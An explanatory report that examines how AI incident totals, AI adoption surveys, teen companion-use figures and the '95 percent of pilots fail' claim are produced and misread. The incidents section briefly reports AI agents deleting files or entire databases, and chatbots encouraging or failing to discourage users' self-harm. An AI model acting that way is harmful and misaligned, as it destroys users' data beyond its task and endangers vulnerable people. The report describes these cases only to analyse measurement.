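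## Counts of AI incidents

Several groups keep lists of harms that AI systems have already caused, whereas nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past cases. The most quoted total comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026 reports that the archive had 362 incidents for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 for 2024. The yearly total had stayed below 100 until 2022.

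The increase shows that editors added more records for 2025 than for 2024. To judge whether AI also became more dangerous, a reader needs to know how an event enters the archive.

### One court filing, from event to incident number

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case, and the motion contained AI-generated legal errors. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, use the case as an example. Under their rules, it would have reached the count as follows:

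1. The firm filed the motion on April 9. Atherton and McGregor normally treat an invented citation in a private draft as a product error. It becomes an incident once it enters a consequential document, such as a court filing.
2. Someone made the error public. AIID relies on news articles, court papers, company statements and other public sources, so an error that a firm quietly fixed would leave no trace there.
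3. Someone submitted a source. Anyone can do this through a form that asks for the title, author, publication date and full text.
4. An editor decided whether the source described an incident. There had to be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a narrow escape from it, and adequate evidence. The harm also had to be something that probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the AI system.
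5. The editor looked for an existing record of the same event. Later articles, court sanctions and apologies go into that record as extra reports and do not add to the count.
6. The event was new to the archive, so it got its own number, 1558.
7. The editor chose a date. The date of the event comes first in order of preference, then the date when harm began. The date of a lawsuit, a first public report or an article is a fallback. Here the filing date was known.

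The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true, which is why many titles in the archive contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

Merging reports into incidents greatly lowers the total. In October 2025 AIID had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who mistook reports for incidents would get a total more than four times as high.

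Editors must also decide whether to record related harms as one incident or several. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. AIID has one entry for the whole scandal, though each family's case could have been its own incident. Every incident also adds one to the total, regardless of severity. A name-reading system that skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony counts as one incident, as does a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

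### Why the totals for past years change

The Sullivan & Cromwell filing has an April date, but it entered the archive between May and July. It probably took at least ten weeks, because a lower number, 1549, belongs to an event of June 17. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists all 148 incidents added in those three months. Sorted by the date of the event, they look like this:

| When the event happened | Incidents added in May to July 2026 |
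|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 56 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 12 |
| No date listed | 4 |

Only 38 percent of the new records describe events from the period in which Atherton added them, so a chart of records by date added would look quite different from a chart by date of event.

Late additions also change the AI Index comparison. Four of the older incidents happened in 2024. Adding this one batch to the published totals gives 237 incidents for 2024 and 403 for 2025, which raises the increase from 2024 to 2025 from 55 to 70 percent. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that past totals keep changing. If both totals come from the same copy of the archive, editors had a year longer to find incidents from 2024, which would make the increase look too small.

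Some additions come from deliberate searches. After reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton went back through the local press for cases that foreign media had missed. Fifteen of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. In the roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton describes similar searches of Balkan news, which found Croatian and Bulgarian cases from as far back as 2023.

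That roundup lists 109 new incidents. The two before it, for August to October 2025 and November 2025 to January 2026, list 101 and 108. This steady pace may reflect how fast the editors can work as much as how often AI causes harm. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) credits only one person, Atherton, as the editing team. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget and rising costs.

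The totals for the earliest years are even less reliable. The AI Incident Database launched in 2020 and, according to its history page, its compilers looked for older incidents by following links from the first three pages of Google results. The AI Index chart is flat in its early years partly because the search for older incidents was so limited.

### Why other lists give different totals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news in many languages and sorts it automatically. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor showed 435 incidents in January 2026, more than AIID had for the whole of 2025. The monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over six months, a rate of about 3,900 a year, which is almost eleven times AIID's total for 2025.

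Much of the gap comes from how the entries are collected. AIID's editors read submissions one at a time, while the OECD's software can process far more articles but often fails to detect that two of them describe the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched both lists for American cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. It found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor and 12 in AIID. Removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD entries left only three individual cases. Of the 12 AIID entries, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were general accounts.

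Definitions differ too. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet is a *hazard*. The OECD's software labelled an entry on AI-enabled weapons a hazard because nobody had reported any harm yet. AIID counts near misses as incidents, so it would count a robot almost crushing a worker as an incident, while the OECD would probably call it a hazard.

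In other cases the OECD's monitor is broader than AIID. It lists an incident in which a face-search company left over nine million facial images in an unsecured database. AIID's rules exclude leaks caused by ordinary security mistakes, even at an AI company, unless an AI system helped cause the harm.

AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") is another public repository. Paeth and colleagues say that it indexes similar public reports using different methods. Its name suggests a broader scope than AIID's, since it could cover simple automation without AI and controversies without harm. For example, a public dispute over a city's plan to install face recognition could be a controversy, but AIID would not count it as an incident until the system had harmed or nearly harmed someone. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents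 and controversies* has "controversies" in its title but uses AIID's numbers.

Stanford HAI points out that AIID and the OECD's monitor both show a sharp rise in recorded incidents. This makes it less likely that the rise comes only from how one editor searches. But both lists depend heavily on the news, so both totals can rise if journalists write more about AI.

### Sorting incidents with language models

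A yearly total doesn't show whether the harms are getting worse. Researchers at MIT therefore use language models to read AIID's reports and classify each incident by severity, cause and type of risk. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well this works.

Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then agreed on a joint answer for each. Eight language models classified the same ten. For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, MIT used a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

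Agreement between the two people was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act. Several models matched or beat the human level on severity, cause and broad type of risk, but four of the eight models scored below zero on the EU categories, which is worse than chance. The researchers then had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, study the mistakes and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 reached or passed the human level on every classification.

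That result is promising, but the test covered only ten incidents, so a single changed answer can move a percentage by ten points. The researchers also tested the clarifications on the incidents that had inspired them, so the improvement may not carry over to others. They plan to hold back some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

The comparison also favors the models. MIT compared each model with the reviewers' joint answer, but compared the reviewers with each other. Each reviewer had helped write the joint answer, so each would probably have agreed with it more than with the other reviewer's first answer. A fairer test would compare both the models and a third person with the joint answer.

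Better sorting could show whether severe cases make up a growing share of the archive, but not whether they make up a growing share of all harm, because the models sort only events that someone has already reported.

### From more incidents to more danger

Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together:

```
recorded incidents = amount of use
                     × harmful events per use
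                     × share of harmful events recorded
```

A 55 percent rise in the total could come from any of the three terms, but only the middle one measures how dangerous AI is to use.

Use of AI certainly grew. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2025 and about 850 million that December. If incidents had risen in proportion, the total would have grown by much more than 55 percent. But many incidents involve deepfakes, self-driving cars or face recognition, and ChatGPT's audience is a poor measure of how much people use those.

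Press attention probably grew as well. The OECD (2025) notes on its monitor that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Databases can also lead to press coverage. Abraham and colleagues describe an AIID blog post that said deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Such coverage could prompt readers to submit more cases of the same type.

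When editors search more, as in Kosovo, the total can rise even if incidents have not become more frequent. A wider definition could also raise it, but that is a weaker explanation here because the October 2026 guide uses, word for word, the definition that Paeth and colleagues gave in 2024. Editors may still have applied that definition more broadly over time, since the AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules.

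AI may still have become more dangerous. In early 2026 Atherton noticed more cases of AI agents deleting files or whole databases. Unlike chatbots that can only write text, these agents can act on a computer by themselves. New abilities may well have raised the risk per use in some areas while better safeguards lowered it in others.

A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey provides a rough check that does not rely on news reports. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 percent of organizations reported at least one AI incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, so the affected organizations seem to have had more incidents each. The survey left out China, and managers can report only the incidents they notice and are willing to admit.

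An invented example shows how the number of incidents can rise by 55 percent while the risk falls:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200 million |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 310 |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 2 | 1.55 |

Incidents have risen by 55 percent while use has doubled, so the rate per user has fallen by 22.5 percent. A headline about the rise would be accurate, and so would one saying that AI has become safer per user, provided that the share of harmful events recorded had stayed the same.

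Suppose instead that editors recorded 10 percent of harmful events in the first year but only 5 percent in the second, because there were too many to keep up with. The true numbers would then be 2,000 and 6,200, or 20 and 31 per million users. The risk per user would have *risen* by 55 percent. Dividing by the number of users corrects only for growth in use, not for changes in what gets recorded.

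Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to people who raise suicidal thoughts or self-harm, without relying on incident counts. They estimate that Americans sought support over these problems in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of conversations with a bad response therefore fell from 60 to 33 percent, even though the number rose.

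The apparent improvement depends on figures from one company, OpenAI, which reported how many of its users showed signs of suicidal planning and how often its successive models gave undesired responses. Mengesha and colleagues applied those figures to every chatbot, including the character apps popular with teenagers. They calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's rate of undesired responses, so the falling share of bad responses comes directly from OpenAI's own result. Under their model, the probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell is only 59 percent.

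Even if the estimate is right, bad responses became less likely in any one conversation but more numerous overall. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot would care more about the rate, while someone planning crisis services would need the total.

### Compulsory reporting and a known denominator

Aviation avoids most of these problems. Airlines must report accidents, the rules define what an accident is, and airlines and regulators know how many flights take off. Safety agencies can therefore publish accident rates per million departures. A year with no accidents on record is good evidence that there were none, because a crash is hard to hide and failing to report one is an offense.

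Self-driving cars are the closest equivalent in AI. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions to the state, which also has records of the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with AIID, which had only 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The average reporting delay was 170 days, and more than half of the months had no incidents. Correcting for delay and distance driven did not make the news-based series reliable enough to measure risk by itself, so the researchers recommend that experts interpret it alongside other evidence. In the talk that credits Atherton, McGregor said that self-driving cars were spreading and becoming safer per mile, but a raw count of crashes can't show both trends.

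Few laws require companies to report AI incidents in general. Two were in force by late 2026. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required a handful of leading developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. New York's RAISE Act adds a similar duty in 2027.

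The AI Act also contains a reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. It was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 or August 2028, so the duty may not apply yet. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no AI-specific reporting duty anywhere else.

These laws will not soon produce a figure like the one for aviation. The EU's reports go to different authorities, and no one has to combine or publish them. California's law covers only extreme events, so a fake kidnapping call or an invented legal citation would normally fall outside it. Neither law provides a measure of AI use from which to calculate an incident rate. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports and creating an agency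 to investigate incidents. If governments do this, recorded incidents will probably jump in the first year simply because more people have to report them.

### What an incomplete record is good for

AIID's editors do not present it as a complete count of AI incidents. Atherton and McGregor expect it to overrepresent rich countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and news in English. They warn against using its counts to compare safety rates without a sound denominator, and they consider it most useful as a record of documented events, public claims and institutional responses.

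Paeth and colleagues explain that the aim is to make similar incidents less likely. They modeled AIID partly on a public catalog of software vulnerabilities, which gives each flaw a number that engineers everywhere can use. They argue that gaps and uncertainty shouldn't stop people from recording AI incidents, since they haven't stopped people from recording incidents in aviation or cybersecurity.

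The case for this is good. A law firm considering drafting motions with AI can learn from Sullivan & Cromwell's case without knowing the national error rate. In the same three-month batch, it would find ten other reported cases in which false citations or quotations reached a court or tribunal, and it could see which checks had failed and how the judges responded. One well-documented case is also enough to refute a claim that some type of harm never happens, even if the rest of the archive is very incomplete.

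Mengesha and colleagues also use the archive's recorded cases as a lower limit on their estimates, since the true amount of harm can't be smaller than what people have reliably documented. At present the limit is usually too low to affect the result. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, AIID had six individual cases, while the estimate of bad responses was 4 million.

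## Figures for how many people and firms use AI

Figures on AI use serve as a denominator for incident counts, and people also cite them directly in arguments about risk. Someone who warns that chatbots harm teenagers needs to know how many teenagers talk to them. Campaigners who think AI is spreading faster than the law can adapt point to how quickly the share of users is growing. People who worry about dependence on AI want to know how much work would stop if the systems failed. Skeptics cite low figures to argue that most businesses have no use for the technology.

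Large, well-known surveys of AI use produce such different figures that every side can find one to support its case. According to surveys available in 2026, about a fifth of American businesses use AI, 53 percent of American employees use it at work, and 89 percent of organizations worldwide use it.

| | Census Bureau | Gallup | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is surveyed | US businesses with employees, except farms | US adults with a full-time or part-time job | Executives and staff in 97 countries |
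| What counts as use | Any business function, in the last two weeks | Own job, at least a few times a year | Regular use in at least one business function |
| Period | December 2025 to May 2026 | August 2026 | May and June 2026 |
| Result | 17 to 20 percent | 53 percent | 89 percent |

The lowest figure is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which estimates the share of businesses that use AI, regardless of size. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter.

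The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs. In August 2026, 16 percent said daily, 32 percent said at least a few times a week, and 53 percent said at least a few times a year. About four in ten people in that last group use AI less than a few times a week. The choice of threshold also changes how fast adoption appears to be growing. A year earlier, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, 45 percent had used AI at least a few times a year and 10 percent had used it daily. The share using AI at least a few times a year therefore rose by less than a fifth in twelve months, while the share using it daily rose by 60 percent. The earlier round had about 23,000 respondents, so chance can explain very little of either change.

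*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Thirty-six percent of them worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, though well under 1 percent of businesses are that large. Of the 1,490 who use AI in their own work and whose rank appears in the report, 44 percent were top executives, such as chief executives and finance directors. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of the world economy, which corrects for too many respondents from one country but not for too many from large companies. McKinsey gives no response rate in its note on methods.

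A large organization can also easily meet the criterion of regular AI use in at least one function. Among respondents whose organizations met it, 44 percent (about 39 percent of all respondents) said they were scaling AI across the enterprise.

McKinsey has also changed its definition several times. To count as an AI user in 2017, an organization had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale, and 20 percent did. In 2018 it only had to embed one AI capability in a process or product, and the figure rose to 47 percent. A chart showing a rise from 20 percent in 2017 to 89 percent in 2026 therefore partly reflects these changes in definition.

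### The Census Bureau's new question

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the bureau changed the ending to "any of its business functions", so the same bakery should now answer yes.

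The reported rate rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent almost at once when the survey question changed. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms the old question had missed, which use AI in areas such as marketing, administration and finance. This explanation is convincing because the old series had been climbing slowly. It rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

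On the new question alone, the share using AI grew by about half, from 17 to 25 percent, which is fast. Comparing the 10 percent of autumn 2025 with the 25 percent of late 2026 makes AI use appear to have grown two and a half times in little more than a year, but 7 of those 15 percentage points came from the new wording. The writer Dror Poleg marks the change of question with a visible break in his chart.

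Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that at least one economist at the bureau opposed the change because it meant starting the series again. Ramp, which sells financial software to businesses, supports the new wording but says that a new question makes the earlier data essentially worthless. That goes too far, because the old answers still show that use for production more than doubled in under two years, which the new answers can't show.

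Surveys of American workers suggested that 35 to 40 percent used AI on the job, while the old Census question, which asked about AI use in production, found only 5 to 7 percent of firms using it. The St. Louis Fed used European data to investigate the gap. In Europe, surveyors show firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. About five times as many European firms say yes as use AI for production. Applying that ratio to the American rate of 7 percent in early 2025 gives an estimate of 34 percent of firms using AI for any purpose, close to the figure for workers.

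The new Census question then tested this estimate, and the result was 17 percent. By then the rate from the old question was 10 percent, for which the European pattern predicts 45 percent. The St. Louis Fed thinks the list of technologies may explain much of the remaining gap, because a manager who says no to "AI" may recognize "speech recognition". Some evidence supports this. The Census Bureau has twice added extra AI questions to its survey, one set covering more technologies and the other more business functions, and found higher rates both times. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the more recent set.

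The St. Louis Fed concludes that the gap between the shares of workers and firms using AI was "mostly illusory". The measured figures support only a weaker conclusion, because the share of firms (17 percent) is still less than half the share of workers (35 to 40 percent). But there was never a good reason to expect the two shares to match.

### Ten invented firms

Suppose a town has ten firms and 1,000 workers. One firm employs 910 people, and the other nine employ ten each. The large firm and one of the small ones, a design studio, have adopted AI. The other eight have not, although a few of their staff occasionally use a chatbot without mentioning it.

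| | Workers | Use AI at least a few times a year | Use AI daily | Does the firm report using AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 910 | 500 | 155 | Yes |
| Design studio | 10 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Eight other small firms, together | 80 | 12 | 0 | No |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 520 | 160 | 2 of 10 |

The share of the town that uses AI is 20 percent if we count firms, 52 percent if we count workers, and 16 percent if we count only daily users. It would be just as accurate to say that 92 percent of the town's workers have an employer that uses AI, because the two firms that use it employ 920 people.

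If the design studio and its staff gave up AI, the rate for firms would fall from 20 to 10 percent, but the rate for workers would fall only from 52 to 51 percent. If the large firm gave it up instead, the rate for firms would also fall to 10 percent, but the rate for workers would fall to 2 percent. The share of firms is therefore not a useful measure of how much of the town's work depends on AI. The share of workers is better but still a weak measure, because it includes people who use a chatbot only twice a year to find a synonym.

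In the Census data, 37 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with 17 to 20 percent of all businesses. Gallup's figure gives large employers more weight because the survey asks employees about the organizations they work for. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 41 percent of employees said in February that their organization had integrated AI. This is close to the Census figure for large businesses, so the two surveys differ much less than the headline numbers suggest.

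McKinsey's 89 percent is harder to reconcile with them. Even if every McKinsey respondent worked for a large company, the group with the highest rate in the Census data, we would expect a figure nearer 40 percent. Companies with billions in revenue may use AI far more than those with 300 staff, and McKinsey's survey covers the whole world. But the most likely reason for much of the gap is that people whose companies use AI are more willing to fill in a consultancy's questionnaire about it, though McKinsey has published nothing that would let an outsider check this.

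Gallup's February survey also suggests that employers don't know about, or don't count, some of the AI use in their organizations. Half of employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 41 percent said their organization had integrated it. So at least 9 percent of employees used AI without saying that their organization had integrated it.

### Young people's AI companions

The share of young people who use AI companions is an adoption figure often used as a warning. The best-known number comes from Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. In April and May 2025, it surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The questionnaire described AI companions as "like digital friends or characters" that people can talk with at any time, and contrasted them with regular assistants that mainly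 answer questions or do tasks.

According to the key findings listed by CHC, a children's mental health organization, 72 percent of the teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and over half used one at least a few times a month. Jacaranda FM's headline, *Three quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks*, rounds up the 72 percent and puts it in the present tense, although that figure includes teenagers who tried a companion once and never went back.

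About one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction or relationships, which covers practicing conversations, emotional support, role-playing, friendship and romance. Only 9 percent had used one as a friend or best friend, according to The Post Millennial's *One third of American teens use AI chatbots for social interaction*. The article treats this as 9 percent of the third, which is probably a misreading. Its shares for the five uses add up to 59 percent, so on that reading at least four in ten of the group would not have used companions for any of the purposes that define it. The figures are consistent if they are shares of all teenagers.

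The same survey can therefore support a headline of 72 percent, about 50 percent, 33 percent or 9 percent.

The Gallup study of November 2026 covered people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Друзей заменяют алгоритмы?* (Antipov, 2026) reports 15,925 respondents, surveyed between May 28 and August 21. The study found that 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. The last figure counts people who used any AI product for companionship, whereas Common Sense Media's 72 percent counts people who had used a companion app for any purpose. Someone who once used a companion app to hear jokes belongs in the 72 percent, but probably wouldn't say that he used AI as a companion.

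Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, first writes that 33 percent in the Gallup result "had an AI companion" and later that they used AI as one. The first wording suggests a lasting relationship, while the second could describe use on a single evening.

Gallup's 33 percent matches Common Sense Media's figure for social uses, but this is weak evidence that either is right. The two surveys covered different ages and countries a year apart, and Common Sense Media's category includes rehearsing a conversation, which many people wouldn't call companionship.

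Other surveys define companion use differently. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five British people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, and that roughly half of those, or about 40 percent of the age group, were regular users. YouthLink Scotland's *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025) describes a survey of 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England, of whom 39 percent had turned to chatbots for "advice, company or support". Most of that 39 percent could have been seeking advice, since twice as many people in the Gallup study had asked AI for advice as had used it for companionship. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University (2026) uses the term "AI companion users" for the 27 percent of American adults online who have used systems such as ChatGPT for social, emotional or personal purposes.

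Even a plain question about frequency can give inconsistent results. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, Gallup's partner in the youth study, had earlier surveyed people aged 13 to 17. *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reported that 36 percent of the Americans and 46 percent of the Brazilians used chatbots daily. Gallup later found daily use of AI at only 20 percent among young people in the United States, Canada and Britain, and almost 40 percent in Brazil. Young Americans are unlikely to have nearly halved their use of AI in less than a year. The surveys covered different age groups, and Gallup did much of its survey during the northern summer holidays, when fewer students have homework to do with a chatbot. The timing could also explain why the drop was smaller in Brazil, where the long school holiday begins in December.

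### What usage logs add

Usage logs record what people do with AI even when they forget how often they use it or are embarrassed to admit that they confide in it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, while 28.8 percent asked for practical guidance and 23.9 percent were about writing.

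The logs count messages and the surveys count people, so the logs don't refute the surveys. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages, and 33 of them send six messages each about their personal lives. Those messages would make up 198 of the 10,000, or about 2 percent, even though a third of the people had confided in AI. Logs from ChatGPT also leave out apps built for companionship, where the share of personal messages is surely much higher. Nor do logs record why someone typed a message, so a student who asks for help with an essay at midnight because nobody else is awake will be counted under writing.

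Logs are better than surveys for measuring how much of something happens on one service, but they can't easily give the share of a country's teenagers who do it, because they record accounts, and one person may have several or a family may share one. The best evidence would come from a random sample of people who agreed to let researchers compare their survey answers with their own logs.

### From exposure to harm

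Common Sense Media uses its figures to argue that, with so many teenagers on these platforms, "even a small percentage experiencing harm translates to significant numbers" of vulnerable young people. The arithmetic works only if the percentage harmed and the number exposed describe the same group. Among 1,000 American teenagers, about 720 have tried an AI companion and about 90 have used one as a friend. If 10 percent of those 90 came to harm, that would be nine teenagers, but applying the same rate to all 720 would give 72.

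The survey's figures on bad experiences need the same care. Jacaranda FM reports that 34 percent of teenage users had felt uncomfortable with something an AI companion said or did, though this was infrequent. Those who felt uncomfortable make up about a quarter of all teenagers, and discomfort is much milder than harm.

None of these shares shows whether companions cause harm. In the Gallup study, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gault quotes the researchers' warning that they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI or the other way round. Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment, which is better suited to finding causes. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for longer became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people.

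Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity. If the result holds up, a count of companion users would miss much of the relevant exposure, because ordinary use can also displace human contact. But the effect was small, and the participants were adults giving up a general assistant, so the experiment doesn't show what companion apps do to teenagers.

### Who gains from a high or a low number

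McKinsey sells advice on AI, and Tinkoff is a global leader of its AI consulting arm. McKinsey gains from a high adoption figure, which suggests to executives that their competitors are already using AI. It also gains from reporting that few companies earn much from AI, since its consultants offer to solve that problem. Gallup, which advises employers on AI adoption, has a similar interest in reporting that experimentation is widespread but regular use is limited. Ramp believes the government undercounted AI use among businesses, and it sells software to those businesses. The Census Bureau has no such commercial interest, which is one reason to prefer its figures. For two years, however, its question produced a number that was too low for the purpose many people used it for.

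Figures on AI companion use come mostly from organizations with a cause. Common Sense Media recommends that no one under 18 use AI companions, so a high number makes its warning more urgent. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization whose work depends on friendships between young people and adults. Companies that make companion apps also benefit from a high number, but because it impresses investors.

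Pinterest appears to have had some part in the Gallup youth study, since the full title of Gallup's launch page, *Boston Children's Hospital*, includes the company's name. The Digital Wellness Lab discloses in *How Digital Media Can Foster Youth Wellbeing* that corporate supporters help fund its research, with no restrictions on how it uses the money. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Pinterest promotes its role in teen wellbeing* that Pinterest has spent much of the year promoting itself as a platform that encourages life offline. The study's finding that in-person friendships matter most suits that message. It is less clear whether Pinterest would want the share of young people with AI companions to be high or low, and neither preference would make the 33 percent figure wrong, so the survey question is a better check on the figure than the sponsor is.

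## The claim that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail

Surveys of AI use don't show whether firms gain from it. The most quoted figure on that question is that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a 26-page report on how companies use generative AI, which produces text, images and code. The report appeared in July 2025 under the name of Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents.

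The report's data do not support the claim. They show that about 5 percent of organizations had succeeded with one kind of AI tool, and that 80 percent had never piloted that kind.

### What the researchers collected

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. They do not name the organizations or explain how they picked the projects.

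Press accounts gave larger numbers than the researchers' report. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, the Fortune article that made the claim famous, reported 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, and other journalists repeated these figures. The smaller numbers are better to use because the researchers give them both at the start of their report and in its appendix. Estrada quotes a sentence from the report word for word, so she had seen some version of it, and she also interviewed its lead author, Aditya Challapally. The larger numbers may have come from him or from another draft. The 150 could also be a misreporting of the 153 leaders who answered the survey, but that wouldn't explain the 350.

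The report defines success in two ways. A note beneath the main chart defines a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". The appendix instead requires deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance targets. According to the appendix, the researchers also measured financial returns six months after the pilot. A tool that answers customers' emails every day and meets its response-time target, but saves little money, would meet the appendix's definition but probably not the note's.

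### The chart and its arithmetic

The 95 percent comes from a chart that compares two kinds of AI. General-purpose chatbots include ChatGPT and Copilot. Task-specific tools are systems that a company builds or buys for one job, such as reviewing contracts. The chart gives these values:

| Out of every 100 organizations | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80 | 60 |
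| Ran a pilot | 50 | 20 |
| Successfully implemented them | 40 | 5 |

For task-specific tools, the 95 organizations without a success break down as follows:

```
never investigated a tool          40
investigated but ran no pilot      40
ran a pilot without success        15
                                   --
total                              95
```

Only 15 of the 95 had a pilot that could fail. Of the 20 organizations that ran one, five succeeded, which is a quarter.

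This calculation assumes that all three percentages are shares of the same total. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complains that the chart doesn't make this clear. But the alternative makes little sense. If each percentage were a share of the one before, only 0.6 percent of organizations would have succeeded, which is less than one out of 52.

Challapally and colleagues also use different denominators for the two kinds of AI. For chatbots, they divide the number of organizations that succeeded by the number that ran a pilot and get a success rate of about 83 percent (the rounded values in the chart give 80). For task-specific tools, they divide by all organizations and report a "95% failure rate". Dividing by the number that ran a pilot in both cases gives success rates of 80 percent for chatbots and 25 percent for task-specific tools. The gap is still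 wide, so the correction does not undermine their argument that companies find chatbots much easier to adopt.

The chart seems to count organizations, and one organization can run many pilots, so the 25 percent isn't the success rate of pilots either. If the 20 organizations ran five pilots each, and five of them had one success each, then 5 of 100 pilots would have succeeded, which would match the headline's 95 percent failure rate by coincidence. The researchers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many of these were now deployed at scale. The report does not include the answers, which would give a success rate per pilot.

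Both percentages also rest on very few cases. The researchers say that the chart's values are based on individual interviews, so the total is probably the 52 organizations, and 5 percent of 52 is two or three. If it was three, the true share among all organizations could easily be between 1 and 16 percent. About ten of the 52 would have run a pilot, and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between 7 and 65 percent. The arithmetic does give a quarter, but that figure is too uncertain to quote as the success rate of corporate AI.

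### Several claims with the same number

The report applies its 5 and 95 percent figures variously to organizations, pilots and tools. Its summary states that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" and, two sentences later, that 5 percent of pilots are "extracting millions in value". Later, 5 percent is the share of custom tools that reach production. An organization could earn a return without making millions, and a tool could reach production and still lose money.

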